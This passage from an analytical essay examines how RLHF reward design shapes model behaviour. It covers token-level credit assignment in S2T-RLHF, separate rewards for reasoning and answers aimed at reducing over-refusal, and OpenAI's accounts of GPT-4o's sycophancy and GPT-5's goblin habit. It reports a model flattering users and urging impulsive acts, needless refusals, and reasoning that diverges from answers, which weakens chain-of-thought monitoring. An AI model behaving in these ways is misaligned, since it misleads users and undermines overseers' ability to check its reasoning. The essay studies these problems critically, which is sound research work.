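Up to this point the shares add up to the original score, but PPO doesn't receive them as rewards. The appendix describes starting with one advantage for the whole response, the score minus a baseline, and using the shares to rescale it for each token:

A_t = A · [(1 − λ) + λ · clip(w_t / average w)]

The weight w_t is the sentence's fraction of the score multiplied by the token's weight within the sentence. The setting λ, which is different from the λ in the regression, controls how much the weights matter, and clipping limits extreme values.

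Suppose the statement has 10 tokens and the lecture and offer have 20 each, with shares of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 spread evenly within each sentence. If λ is 0.5 and nothing is clipped, the multipliers are 1.5 for the statement, 0.75 for the lecture and 1 for the offer. When the whole refusal has an advantage of +1, each token in the lecture gets +0.75, so the update still makes the lecture more likely. When the refusal has an advantage of −1, each token in the lecture gets −0.75 and each token in the statement gets −1.5, so the sentence the developer wants to keep gets the larger penalty.

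Averaging over many responses normally corrects such mistakes, but unequal multipliers can prevent this. Let A_L and A_N be the average advantages of responses with and without a lecture, and m_L and m_N the multipliers where the two diverge. If p is the probability of lecturing, the average push on its log-odds is

p(1 − p)(m_L · A_L − m_N · A_N)

For example, the multiplier might be 0.75 for starting the lecture and 1 for going straight to the offer. If refusals score above the baseline, with advantages of 0.9 for the lecture and 1.1 for the offer, the bracket is −0.425, and training discourages the lecture more strongly than the true difference of −0.2 would. If refusals score below the baseline, with advantages of −1.1 and −0.9, the bracket is +0.075, and training encourages the lecture even though the reward model scores it 0.2 lower. This could easily happen if the baseline is an average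 over a batch in which most other responses are more helpful than refusals.

The guarantee about the best policy therefore doesn't cover the advantages that Chen and colleagues use. *ARCA* (2026) describes token weighting as redistributing credit without changing the reward signal. The score does stay the same, but weighting can still change the direction of the average update when the weights depend on the chosen token or on later text.

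A newer method, *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), reduces the problem by letting the weights depend on the sign of the advantage. It uses the reward model's gradients to estimate whether making each token more likely would raise the score. Tokens that would lower the score get less reinforcement in a good response and more of the penalty in a bad one. If the lecture's multiplier in the second case were 1.25, the bracket would be −0.475, so training would discourage lecturing in both cases. The method beat GRPO on average in four settings with Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 8B, but the measures were general answer quality and the training reward model's own score.

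### Results against other methods

Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B with PPO on HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. A 2-billion-parameter reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, supplied the scores. GPT-4o-mini and a larger reward model, RM-Gemma-7B, compared S2T-RLHF's responses with those of each alternative. The last two rows of the table show versions of S2T-RLHF that replace one stage with an even division of the score.

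| S2T-RLHF compared with | GPT-4o-mini: win / lose / tie | RM-Gemma-7B: win / lose / tie |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 53.0% / 36.5% / 10.5% | 51.1% / 39.5% / 9.4% |
| ABC | 51.5% / 38.0% / 10.4% | 48.7% / 43.8% / 7.5% |
| SCAR | 48.1% / 43.1% / 8.8% | 45.8% / 44.1% / 10.1% |
| Sentence shares only | 54.5% / 35.4% / 10.1% | 49.5% / 44.6% / 5.9% |
| Token weights only | 48.6% / 41.6% / 9.8% | 52.2% / 43.5% / 4.3% |

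S2T-RLHF won more often than it lost in every row. Its lead over ordinary RLHF was substantial, but its lead over SCAR was only 1.7 points according to RM-Gemma-7B. A gap that small would need about 12,000 comparisons to reach two standard errors. The lead over SCAR was larger, about 10 points, in further experiments with Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B as the policy.

RM-Gemma-7B also rated S2T-RLHF above ordinary RLHF on four other sets of prompts, most of them about toxicity or safety. But it rated ABC above S2T-RLHF on both toxicity sets, and SCAR above S2T-RLHF on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

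Which stage matters more depends on the evaluator. Removing the token weights caused the larger loss with GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator, while removing the sentence shares caused the larger loss with RM-Gemma-7B. Further ablations compared several versions directly with ordinary RLHF. The full method led by 15.0 points, a version with equal shares for every sentence by 12.6, and one with equal weights for every token in a sentence by 9.4.

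The more elaborate parts seem to add little to preference. Replacing the Dirichlet network with a simpler one reduced the lead over RLHF from 15.0 points to 14.4. This 0.6-point drop could easily be noise, since the full method's lead is 16.5 points in the main results, 1.5 points higher than in this comparison.

### Whether training became more stable

Chen and colleagues present stability as the main benefit. They measured it over three runs, early in training (the first 1,000 steps) and late (steps 5,000 to 6,000). Lower numbers are meant to be better.

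| Method | Change in objective per step, early | Change in objective per step, late | Movement from starting model (KL), late | Variance of reward scores, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 0.0113 | 0.0111 | 0.0052 | 0.24 |
| Sentence shares only | 0.0013 | 0.0087 | 0.0062 | 0.40 |
| Token weights only | 0.0062 | 0.0095 | 0.0090 | 0.43 |
| S2T-RLHF | 0.0010 | 0.0072 | 0.0084 | 0.45 |

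PPO's objective fluctuated about eleven times less with S2T-RLHF early in training, but only about a third less later. Ordinary RLHF stayed closer to the starting model late in training and had the least variable reward scores in both periods. Chen and colleagues argue that variable scores don't necessarily mean unstable updates. That is fair, but it means the evidence for greater stability is mostly the smaller fluctuation in PPO's objective. The reported spreads on that measure are larger than the averages, for example 0.0010 ± 0.0130 for S2T-RLHF early in training.

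Bargaining did better on this measure than dividing the score evenly among sentences, which gave 0.0062 early in training. But dividing the score in proportion to sentence length gave 0.0023, achieving about three-quarters of bargaining's improvement over even division without estimating influence.

The stress tests covered the first 500 updates at learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁶ in the main experiments. As the rate rose, the version with only token weights moved away from the starting model fastest and fluctuated the most. S2T-RLHF reduced both problems. But at the highest rate, ordinary RLHF and the version with only sentence shares typically stayed closest to the starting model, so these tests are better evidence against fine-grained token weights than against a single score.

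Pretraining the token network and then keeping it fixed didn't make training more stable. Chen and colleagues infer that the benefit comes from limiting how much token weights can vary, rather than from learning which words are important.

They also repeated the training with a KL setting of 0.1, which they describe as a stricter limit on how far the model can move. If this setting is the weight of the KL penalty, it is a looser limit than the 0.15 used in the main experiments. Training with token weights alone still fluctuated most.

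### The collapse of ABC and SCAR

In a run at the highest learning rate, 1 × 10⁻⁵, the training reward for both ABC and SCAR fell below zero and stayed negative for much of the run, while the policy kept moving away from its starting point. ABC's KL curve also began to spike after about 450 steps. S2T-RLHF's reward stayed comparatively steady.

This fits the argument that assigning credit to single tokens can amplify noise. But it is only one illustrative run, and the methods differ in more than unit size. S2T-RLHF also mixes its token weights with the undivided advantage and clips them, which directly limits the size of any token's credit. Applying the same limits to ABC and SCAR would show whether fine division or unlimited weights caused the collapse.

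Neither method always fails at such rates. Cao and colleagues trained SCAR on HH-RLHF dialogue at an even higher rate, 1.41 × 10⁻⁵, and got good results on average over five runs, though with a different policy, a different reward model and a stronger KL penalty. They recommend dividing the score among sentences for long responses, whereas Chen and colleagues describe their SCAR baseline as dividing it among tokens. The collapse may therefore have more to do with the token-level version than with Shapley values.

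### Computing cost

All the training ran on one A100 GPU, a data-centre chip.

| Method | Seconds per training step | Increase over ordinary RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 11.67 | None |
| ABC | 13.24 | 13.5% |
| S2T-RLHF | 21.18 | 81.5% |
| SCAR | 26.98 | 131.2% |

Nearly all of S2T-RLHF's extra time goes to scoring the versions with missing words, which takes 8.81 seconds per step. Bargaining takes 0.12 seconds and the token network 0.61. The comparisons trained every method for the same number of steps, but ordinary RLHF could complete about 1,800 steps in the time S2T-RLHF needs for 1,000. A comparison at equal computing time would be more useful to a developer choosing between them.

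Larger units can reduce the compute needed for training. In Cao and colleagues' summarisation experiment, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours with tokens as the units and 7 with phrases, with comparable rewards.

### Whether it gives control over refusals

Chen and colleagues name "limited controllability over fine-grained generation behavior" as one of the problems with a single score. But neither the main experiments nor the appendices measure control over a particular behaviour, for example by counting lectures, apologies or needless refusals, or by rating tone.

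The closest evidence comes from SafeRLHF, a safety preference dataset that covers refusals. On it, RM-Gemma-7B scored S2T-RLHF's responses above ordinary RLHF's by 53.5% to 45.3%. These figures don't show whether the higher-scoring responses were refusals or how any refusals were worded. The responses may have scored higher because they were longer or more helpful.

The method also doesn't give developers a setting for tone. Its adjustable values control how strongly the token weights vary and how the bargaining calculation runs, and none of them penalizes a lecturing tone. If the reward model doesn't give lecturing responses lower scores, dividing those scores among sentences and words can't add that penalty.

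A separate grader could supply the preference by subtracting a penalty for lecturing from the score before the division. But if the penalty lowered the refusal's score from 1.0 to 0.5, a lecture with a 20% share would still receive +0.1. The policy would have to learn from the lower total, which it could do without the division. To test whether the division helps, the developer could train one model on the divided score and another on the undivided score for the same computing time, then count the lectures in their refusals and check that the offers of help remain.

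## Separate rewards for a model's reasoning and its answer

Dividing one score among sentences doesn't help a developer who wants opposite behaviour in two parts of the same output. Such behaviour is easy to study in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, because a marker separates the two parts. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, rewarded a small model for exploring unsafe readings of harmful prompts in its reasoning while keeping its answers safe. They hoped this would reduce over-refusal.

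### Why explore an unsafe reading

The idea comes from mathematics, where a reasoning model can try a wrong approach, find the mistake and correct it. Kim and Kumar argue that ambiguous requests call for similar exploration, because a model that has worked through the harmful reading of a request should be better at telling whether the user means that or something innocent.

They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open models with 1.7 to 20 billion parameters. The reasoning rarely became harmful, and when it did, the answer tended to become less safe too. *SafeRBench* (2025) found a rank correlation of about 0.92 between the density of risky content in the reasoning and the risk level of the answer.

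The test shows why it is hard to train a model to do both things Kim and Kumar wanted, since the two behaviours seldom occur together. It doesn't show that a lack of exploration causes over-refusal, because all the prompts were harmful and a cautious model may have had nothing to explore.

### Three ways to apply two rewards

Half of the training prompts were harmful. For these, a content classifier gave each part of the output a harm score, M, which is the highest score in any category of harm. The two rewards were

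reasoning reward = min(M(reasoning), 0.3)

answer reward = 1 − M(answer)

The cap of 0.3 limits the incentive to write extreme content. For harmless prompts, every token received the same helpfulness reward, which also depended on whether the model refused.

The researchers compared three ways of applying the rewards for harmful prompts:

- Every token receives the answer reward, and the reasoning has no reward of its own.
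- Every token receives the sum of the two rewards.
- Reasoning tokens receive only the reasoning reward, and answer tokens only the answer reward.

Suppose the policy writes two responses to a harmful prompt. Response A's reasoning explores the unsafe reading of the prompt and earns 0.3, but its answer includes some unsafe detail and earns 0.8. Response B earns 0 for its reasoning and 1.0 for its answer. In a group of two, GRPO gives the higher score an advantage of +1 and the lower score −1.

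| Design | A's reasoning | A's answer | B's reasoning | B's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reward for every token | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Sum for every token | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Separate rewards | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

With the sum, A wins by 1.1 to 1.0, so training reinforces its poorer answer. Only separate rewards reinforce A's reasoning and B's answer.

Averaging over many samples partly solves this problem, as it does for lectures. The reasoning reward is determined before the answer begins, so adding it makes the answer's training signal noisier but doesn't bias it, apart from the effects of normalisation.

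For the reasoning, the average signal itself changes. Let ΔH be the amount by which exploring raises the reasoning reward, and ΔS the resulting change in the expected answer reward. If the policy explores with probability p, the average push on its log-odds of exploring is

sum for every token: p(1 − p)(ΔH + ΔS)

separate rewards: p(1 − p)ΔH

If exploring raises the reasoning reward by 0.2 but lowers the expected answer reward by 0.3, summing the rewards discourages exploration, while separate rewards encourage it because they leave out the reasoning's effect on the answer. That omission would usually be a flaw, but here the aim was to break the link between harmful reasoning and harmful answers.

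### What happened in training

With the summed reward, answers to harmful prompts soon became safe, but the reasoning kept getting more harmful, well past the point where this was useful. Harmful reasoning also spread to harmless prompts, where the answers became less helpful.

Kim and Kumar blame this on a difference in speed. Once nearly all the answers are safe, ΔS is close to zero and only the reasoning reward still differs between responses. GRPO's normalisation probably makes this worse by turning even slight differences in the reasoning reward into full-sized advantages. The cap may not help much, since a policy whose average is already above 0.3 can still gain by raising it further, so that fewer samples fall below 0.3.

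To balance the two rewards, the researchers next left out responses whose answers already had the maximum safety score. The reasoning then became less harmful over training, although the reasoning reward was still higher for harmful reasoning. Answer safety still varied among the remaining responses and tended to be lower after harmful reasoning, so the loss in the answer reward outweighed the gain in the reasoning reward.

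With separate rewards, harmful exploration rose without growing uncontrollably and the answers stayed safe, as intended. Kim and Kumar calculated GRPO's mean and standard deviation separately for the reasoning and the answers, so each response had two advantages. This version also skipped responses whose answer advantage was zero. That filter may partly explain the result, because it stops updates to the reasoning once all the answers in a group are equally safe. The three training runs they compare don't isolate the filter's effect from that of the separate rewards.

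### Safety and over-refusal

The final model, SEAR-1.5B, has 1.5 billion parameters. Its training started from a checkpoint made for TARS, an earlier method for training models to reason about safety (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025, *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*). Results varied between runs and checkpoints, so the researchers trained SEAR four times and averaged the weights into one model. They did the same for the two baselines that used other reward designs.

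They measured safety as the share of attacks that a model resisted, averaged over two automated attack methods. They measured compliance as the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model didn't refuse, averaged over three benchmarks. They combined safety, s, and compliance, c, in a quadratic mean, √((s² + c²) / 2).

| Model | Combined score | Lowest that either rate could be |
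|---|---|---|
| SEAR-1.5B, separate rewards | 0.930 | 85% |
| Same size, summed reward | 0.910 | 81% |
| Same size, answer reward only | 0.892 | 77% |
| TARS-7B | 0.909 | 81% |

Kim and Kumar show the separate rates only in a plot. The last column follows from the formula, since neither rate can exceed 100%.

SEAR-1.5B did best, and scored higher than a TARS model with over four times as many parameters. The comparison with models of the same size is more informative, because those models share SEAR's training data, starting checkpoint and reward models. Rewarding exploration raised the combined score by 0.018, and separating the rewards added another 0.020.

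The combined score doesn't show how much of this gain came from fewer needless refusals. A quadratic mean also gives uneven results a higher score than even ones with the same average. A model with 100% safety and 80% compliance would score 0.906, while a model with 90% on both would score 0.900. The harmonic mean that OpenAI used to evaluate Rule-Based Rewards would rank the second model higher, at 0.900 compared with 0.889.

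In another test, an attacker replaced the start of the model's reasoning with harmful text written by a different model. The figures are average safety scores for the final answers to two sets of harmful prompts.

| Model | ClearHarm | Fortress |
|---|---|---|
| SEAR-1.5B | 0.901 | 0.815 |
| Summed reward | 0.894 | 0.798 |
| Answer reward only | 0.869 | 0.769 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.610 | 0.677 |

SEAR was again the safest, but the model trained with the summed reward already had most of the same lead over the answer-only model. Rewarding exploration seems to have mattered more here than applying each reward only to its own part of the output.

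It is also unclear whether SEAR's exploration helps determine its answers. Separate rewards could teach a model to write harmful reasoning that doesn't affect its answer, and such a model would resist this attack well. Kim and Kumar found that SEAR's reasoning was about as relevant to the prompt as TARS's, but reasoning can be relevant without influencing the answer.

### When only the answer earns reward

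In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's answers depend on the reasoning before them. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and rewarded only the final answer. To measure dependence, they cut off the reasoning after each token and recorded how much this changed the probability of the model's answer.

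After training, answers depended less on the reasoning in 19 of the 40 tasks. In 17 tasks, the reasoning also became less useful to a second model trying to reach the answer without seeing the question. Both measures rose reliably only in tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. When Yu and colleagues added rewards for the two properties, both improved and accuracy held up. The same truncation test on SEAR-1.5B would help show whether its exploration affects its answers.

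An answer can also change while the reasoning stays the same. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, rewarded answers for exceeding a stated word limit. The models learned to exceed it, but in their reasoning they still mostly planned to stay within it. By contrast, in Kim and Kumar's filtered run, pressure for safer answers made the reasoning safer too. A developer therefore can't assume that an answer reward will either leave the reasoning unchanged or improve it.

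In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) attribute mismatches between reasoning and answer, where one is safe and the other unsafe, to rewards that score only the answer. Across five models, these mismatches made up 0% to 26% of responses to one set of harmful prompts. The models differ in much more than their rewards, so this is weak evidence about the cause.

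### Rewarding safe reasoning instead

Harmful reasoning is itself a risk if users can read it. In *One Model, Two Modes*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used separate advantages for reasoning and answers to make the reasoning safer without discouraging safe answers. Their method, DuoAlign, trains models that can answer with or without written reasoning.

A safe answer to a harmful prompt earns 0.6 and an unsafe one −1. The reasoning normally gets the same reward as the answer, but loses 1 point, down to a minimum of −1, if any of the output is unsafe. When a safe answer follows unsafe reasoning, the answer tokens therefore get 0.6 and the reasoning tokens −0.4. When the answer is unsafe, both get −1, so the reasoning's reward still depends on the answer it leads to, unlike in SEAR.

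For Qwen3.5-4B with reasoning switched on, the share of difficult harmful prompts that produced unsafe content anywhere in the output fell from 54.6% to 26.0%. Over-refusal increased somewhat, with the share of suspicious-looking but harmless prompts that the model answered both with and without reasoning falling from 86.5% to 81.6%. The contribution of separate advantages is unknown, because Wang and colleagues also changed how the two modes influence each other during training and none of their ablations gives every token a combined reward.

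### Both parts share the same parameters

A reward applied only to the reasoning tokens or only to the answer tokens still updates parameters that both parts use. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *MCPDisCo*, a study of agents that reason and then call external tools. They add that each action also depends on the reasoning before it, so the two parts would interact even if rewards were assigned perfectly.

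Their remedy is to correct the gradients as well. Suppose a policy has only two parameters. The reasoning reward pushes them in the direction (1, 0), and the tool reward in the direction (−2, 2). The plain sum is (−1, 2), which moves the first parameter the wrong way for reasoning. The correction removes from each gradient the component that opposes the other:

reasoning: (1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5)

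tools: (−2, 2) becomes (0, 2)

The new sum is (0.5, 2.5), and a small enough step in that direction improves both rewards. Larger steps or noisy gradients can still do harm.

In a test with 95 tasks, the original Qwen3-4B model completed 15. Training with the summed reward on every token raised this to 23, separate rewards without the gradient correction to 21, and the full method to 25. These are single runs, and the differences between the three methods are too small to rank them, but the results give no reason to think that separating rewards is enough by itself.

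### From reasoning and answers to lectures and offers

SEAR doesn't train refusal style. On harmful prompts, a bare apology can earn the full answer reward, and offering the alternatives that safe-completion training encourages earns no credit. The paper's appendix includes a five-step scale of refusal severity, with moralising and scolding at the top. But a response gets the highest level that clearly applies, so a refusal with one scolding sentence would be rated at the top even if it also offered something useful.

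A developer could borrow the method by giving the lecture in a refusal its own reward. They would first have to find the lecture, since no marker shows where it begins and ends. Text can also be divided by meaning. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a method that splits reasoning where it first reaches the correct answer and treats the rest as inefficient. The end of a lecture is harder to define, because a sentence such as "Reading their messages could damage their trust, so try talking to them first" both moralises and helps.

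It is also harder to choose what to compare a lecture with, because many refusals have no lecture, whereas every SEAR response has both reasoning and an answer. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) describes comparing actions only with others of the same type, which could reinforce some lectures here. Suppose three of eight refusals contain lectures that score −0.9, −0.5 and −0.4. Their average is −0.6, so the two milder lectures are above average and training would reinforce them. If the five refusals without a lecture count as 0, the average rises to −0.225 and all three lectures get a negative advantage.

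Even with the right comparison, the policy could move the moralising to a part of the refusal that the penalty doesn't cover. It might drop the lecture about the partner's phone but end by offering to help the user become a more trustworthy partner. A tone score for the whole answer could catch this, although it would again penalise every sentence, not just the moralising ones.

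## Flattery in GPT-4o and goblins in GPT-5

Developers can also lose control of tone in conversations they aren't measuring. OpenAI has published accounts of two such incidents in ChatGPT. In April 2025, an update caused GPT-4o to flatter its users after OpenAI added a reward based on user feedback. From late 2025, GPT-5 models mentioned goblins more and more often, which OpenAI traced to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality.

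### A new reward changes the balance

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with many reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this, in an early assessment, to changes that each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the effect.

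OpenAI hasn't published the weights, but an example with invented ones shows how this can happen. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one.

| Signal | Weight | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Candid answer's weighted lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary reward | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
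| Another new signal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.2 |

With only the primary reward, the candid answer leads by 0.3. Adding either new signal cuts the lead to 0.1, and adding both puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.1. The primary reward and its weight stay the same throughout.

Flattery becomes more common well before it scores higher than candour. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often and the KL weight β is 0.1, the best policy is candid 95% of the time with the primary reward alone, 73% with one new signal and 27% with both. A developer who tested each new signal separately and checked only which answer scored higher would find nothing wrong, although flattery would already be more than five times as common as with the primary reward alone.

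### Why the tests missed the flattery

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. But none of the evaluations it used to decide whether to launch tracked sycophancy.

The A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model, also looked good. They measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage. The update had trained the model on the same kind of feedback, so a model that had learned to win approval through flattery would also have done well in these tests.

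Users may also like an answer before they find out whether its advice was any good. OpenAI admitted in its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But they weren't explicitly testing for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it liked it, and later said the launch was "the wrong call".

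### The rollback and new checks

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

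OpenAI then added sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with behaviour or personality, even if A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgement. It planned to add a trial phase for volunteers and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. GPT-5 later had a separate reward signal for sycophancy, which let developers penalise flattery directly instead of relying on a general reward to discourage it.

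Neither of OpenAI's posts gives a figure for how much flattery increased or reports retraining the model without the feedback reward, so we don't know how much the reward contributed. Vladimir Gubailovsky reports on the Russian site TechInsider that Stanford researchers found newer language models had become more inclined to agree with users.

OpenAI also promised users a choice of personalities, because a single default couldn't suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. The goblins came from one of the personalities ChatGPT later offered.

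### Goblins and the Nerdy personality

The system prompt for the "Nerdy" personality described a playful, wise mentor who undercuts pretension and enjoys the world's strangeness. OpenAI also rewarded the model during reinforcement learning for adopting this personality.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that creature words were concentrated in the Nerdy personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7%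 of all mentions of goblins.

To compare it with the other personalities, we divide each group's share of mentions by its share of responses:

Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7

everything else: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.34

ChatGPT mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response with the Nerdy personality as without it. This difference doesn't show that the reward was responsible, because the prompt also asked for playful language and people who chose the personality may have talked more about games and fantasy.

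### Auditing a reward with matched outputs

OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the habit. Using Codex, its coding agent, it examined responses that the model had written during reinforcement learning. The audit compared responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't, to see whether any reward signal favoured the creatures. In its simplest form, such an audit calculates for each task

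uplift = average reward with a creature word − average reward without one

If the responses with goblins average 0.70 and the others 0.62, the uplift is 0.08.

The audit should compare responses to the same task. Responses to a request for a fantasy story mention goblins more often than answers to a tax question, and they may also earn more reward for being playful. If the audit pooled all the tasks, goblins would seem to raise the reward even if they had no effect on it.

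The Nerdy reward stood out because it gave higher scores to responses with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets, whereas a reward unaffected by creature words would do so in about half. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were or how much higher the scores were. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with the reward favouring creature words in 16. If those 21 datasets were independent, an unaffected reward would have about a 1.3% chance of favouring creature words in 16 or more. But the audit was looking for a reward that stood out, and the more rewards it checked, the more likely it was to find one by chance. With 20 unaffected rewards, the probability that at least one would reach 16 out of 21 is about 23%. The same percentage across more datasets would be stronger evidence that the Nerdy reward favoured creature words.

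Matching responses by task also doesn't isolate the effect of the word "goblin". A response that contains it may be funnier throughout, and OpenAI had designed the reward to favour playful writing. A stricter audit would change "a little goblin in your code" to "a little bug in your code", leave the rest of the response unchanged and score it again. If the score fell, the reward would favour the word. If it didn't, the reward would probably favour a playful style that often includes goblins, and developers might need a separate penalty for the word to remove it while keeping the style.

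### How the habit spread

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, so it doesn't directly explain mentions of goblins in other conversations. OpenAI therefore tracked how often these mentions appeared with and without the prompt during training. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

We would expect this if training had changed parameters that affect the word in every conversation. For a rare word, adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the probability by nearly the same factor, whatever the starting point. An increase of 0.69 doubles it, so a rate of 78 in 100,000 becomes 156, while a rate of 1 in 100,000 becomes 2. Most of the additional mentions of goblins still appear under the Nerdy prompt, but the rate rises by about the same factor without it.

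The factor p(1 − p) may also explain why the habit grew slowly. It makes the push towards a favoured word nearly 50 times stronger when the word's rate, p, is 5% than when it is 0.1%, so the word spreads slowly while it is rare and then faster.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Rewarded responses sometimes contained goblins, and OpenAI reused some of the model's own responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A model trained on those examples uses the word more readily even before reinforcement learning starts. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

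However, the habit grew unevenly across personalities. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports, from OpenAI's charts, that goblin mentions rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by 3,881% (about 40-fold) in the Nerdy personality, 737% in Quirky and 265% in Friendly, but fell in Efficient and Professional. These figures come from users' conversations rather than training samples, so they don't contradict OpenAI's finding. They suggest that a personality's instructions can suppress a habit the model has learned.

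### What OpenAI measured and what it inferred

| Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|
| The Nerdy reward favoured creature words in most datasets | The reward caused the rise under the Nerdy prompt |
| Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt | The habit spread from Nerdy training to other conversations |
| GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many creature words | Reusing the model's responses strengthened the habit |

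The explanation is plausible, and the findings fit together well. But OpenAI did not publish a comparison of two models trained identically except that one lacked the Nerdy reward, so some other change could have made goblins more common both with and without the prompt. How much each cause contributed is even less certain, because the reward and the reused responses affected the same models.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment of the kind that is missing here. It studies whether a preference in a judge's prompt can reach a model that learns only from the judge's scores. Two judges with different preferences score every response. The researchers split the reward into c, the mean of the two scores, and s, half the difference between them, then train on

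r = c + α · s

An α of 1 gives one judge's ordinary score, while an α of 0 removes whatever is specific to that judge. With α at 0, the model no longer picked up the preference in either setting the researchers tried, but it still learned the required format. The part they removed made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance.

OpenAI could run a similar test by scoring responses with the Nerdy reward and with a version that neither rewards nor penalises mentions of creatures. The effect might depend on details such as wording, though. In one setting in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, the model picked up a preference when the judge's prompt used the original wording, but not when it expressed the same preference in either of two other ways.

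### Removing the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 dropped. The drop did not require a change to the model. If everyone who used Nerdy had moved to the other personalities and seen goblins mentioned at those personalities' average rate, total mentions would have fallen by about 66%.

OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins from training and filtered out training data containing the creature words. A word filter can discard useful text, so someone has to check which uses are tics. OpenAI found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A filter also catches only the words on its list, so a model still rewarded for whimsical metaphors could pick up a different one.

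These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI therefore added an instruction in Codex not to mention goblins and similar creatures unless they were clearly relevant. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), users noticed the instruction after the model's release, and the attention seems to have prompted OpenAI's public account. PC Gamer criticised the instruction as a "band aid solution". That seems fair for GPT-5.5, because the instruction didn't change the model's parameters, but the changes to the reward and data dealt with the suspected cause in later training.

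Quick tests by outsiders could miss the habit. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes an attempt, lasting about an hour, to get five GPT-5 models to mention goblins. Asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, the models mentioned goblins in at most 1 response out of 10, and GPT-5.5 never did. The article treated this as evidence against RLHF as the cause, then added a link to OpenAI's explanation when it appeared. Meanwhile, LM Arena, a site where people compare models, had seen the increase in goblin mentions in its own traffic.

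If a model mentions goblins in 1% of its responses, ten samples will contain none about 90% of the time. It takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing even one, and many more to measure an increase. The rate also depends on the prompts. One commenter who had asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humour got goblins repeatedly, although saying that they liked the goblins may have encouraged more.

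### Later evidence about habits that spread

Models from several companies have since shown another verbal habit. Dellinger (2026), in *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named 'Elias Thorne'?*, reports that Cornell researchers collected about 20,000 stories from models including GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Eleven words, including "lighthouse", "clockmaker" and "Elias", appeared in 88% of them. Safety and alignment training may be involved, but this link is more tentative than the one OpenAI found for goblins.

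Removing the prompt that first triggered a habit may not stop it, because other prompts can trigger it too. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes models that learned to associate two behaviours through fine-tuning. When a system prompt asked for only one of them, the other also appeared, at rates of 45% to 56% in the three cases with the largest effects. A prompt for a playful tone could bring back mentions of goblins in a model that has learned to associate the two.

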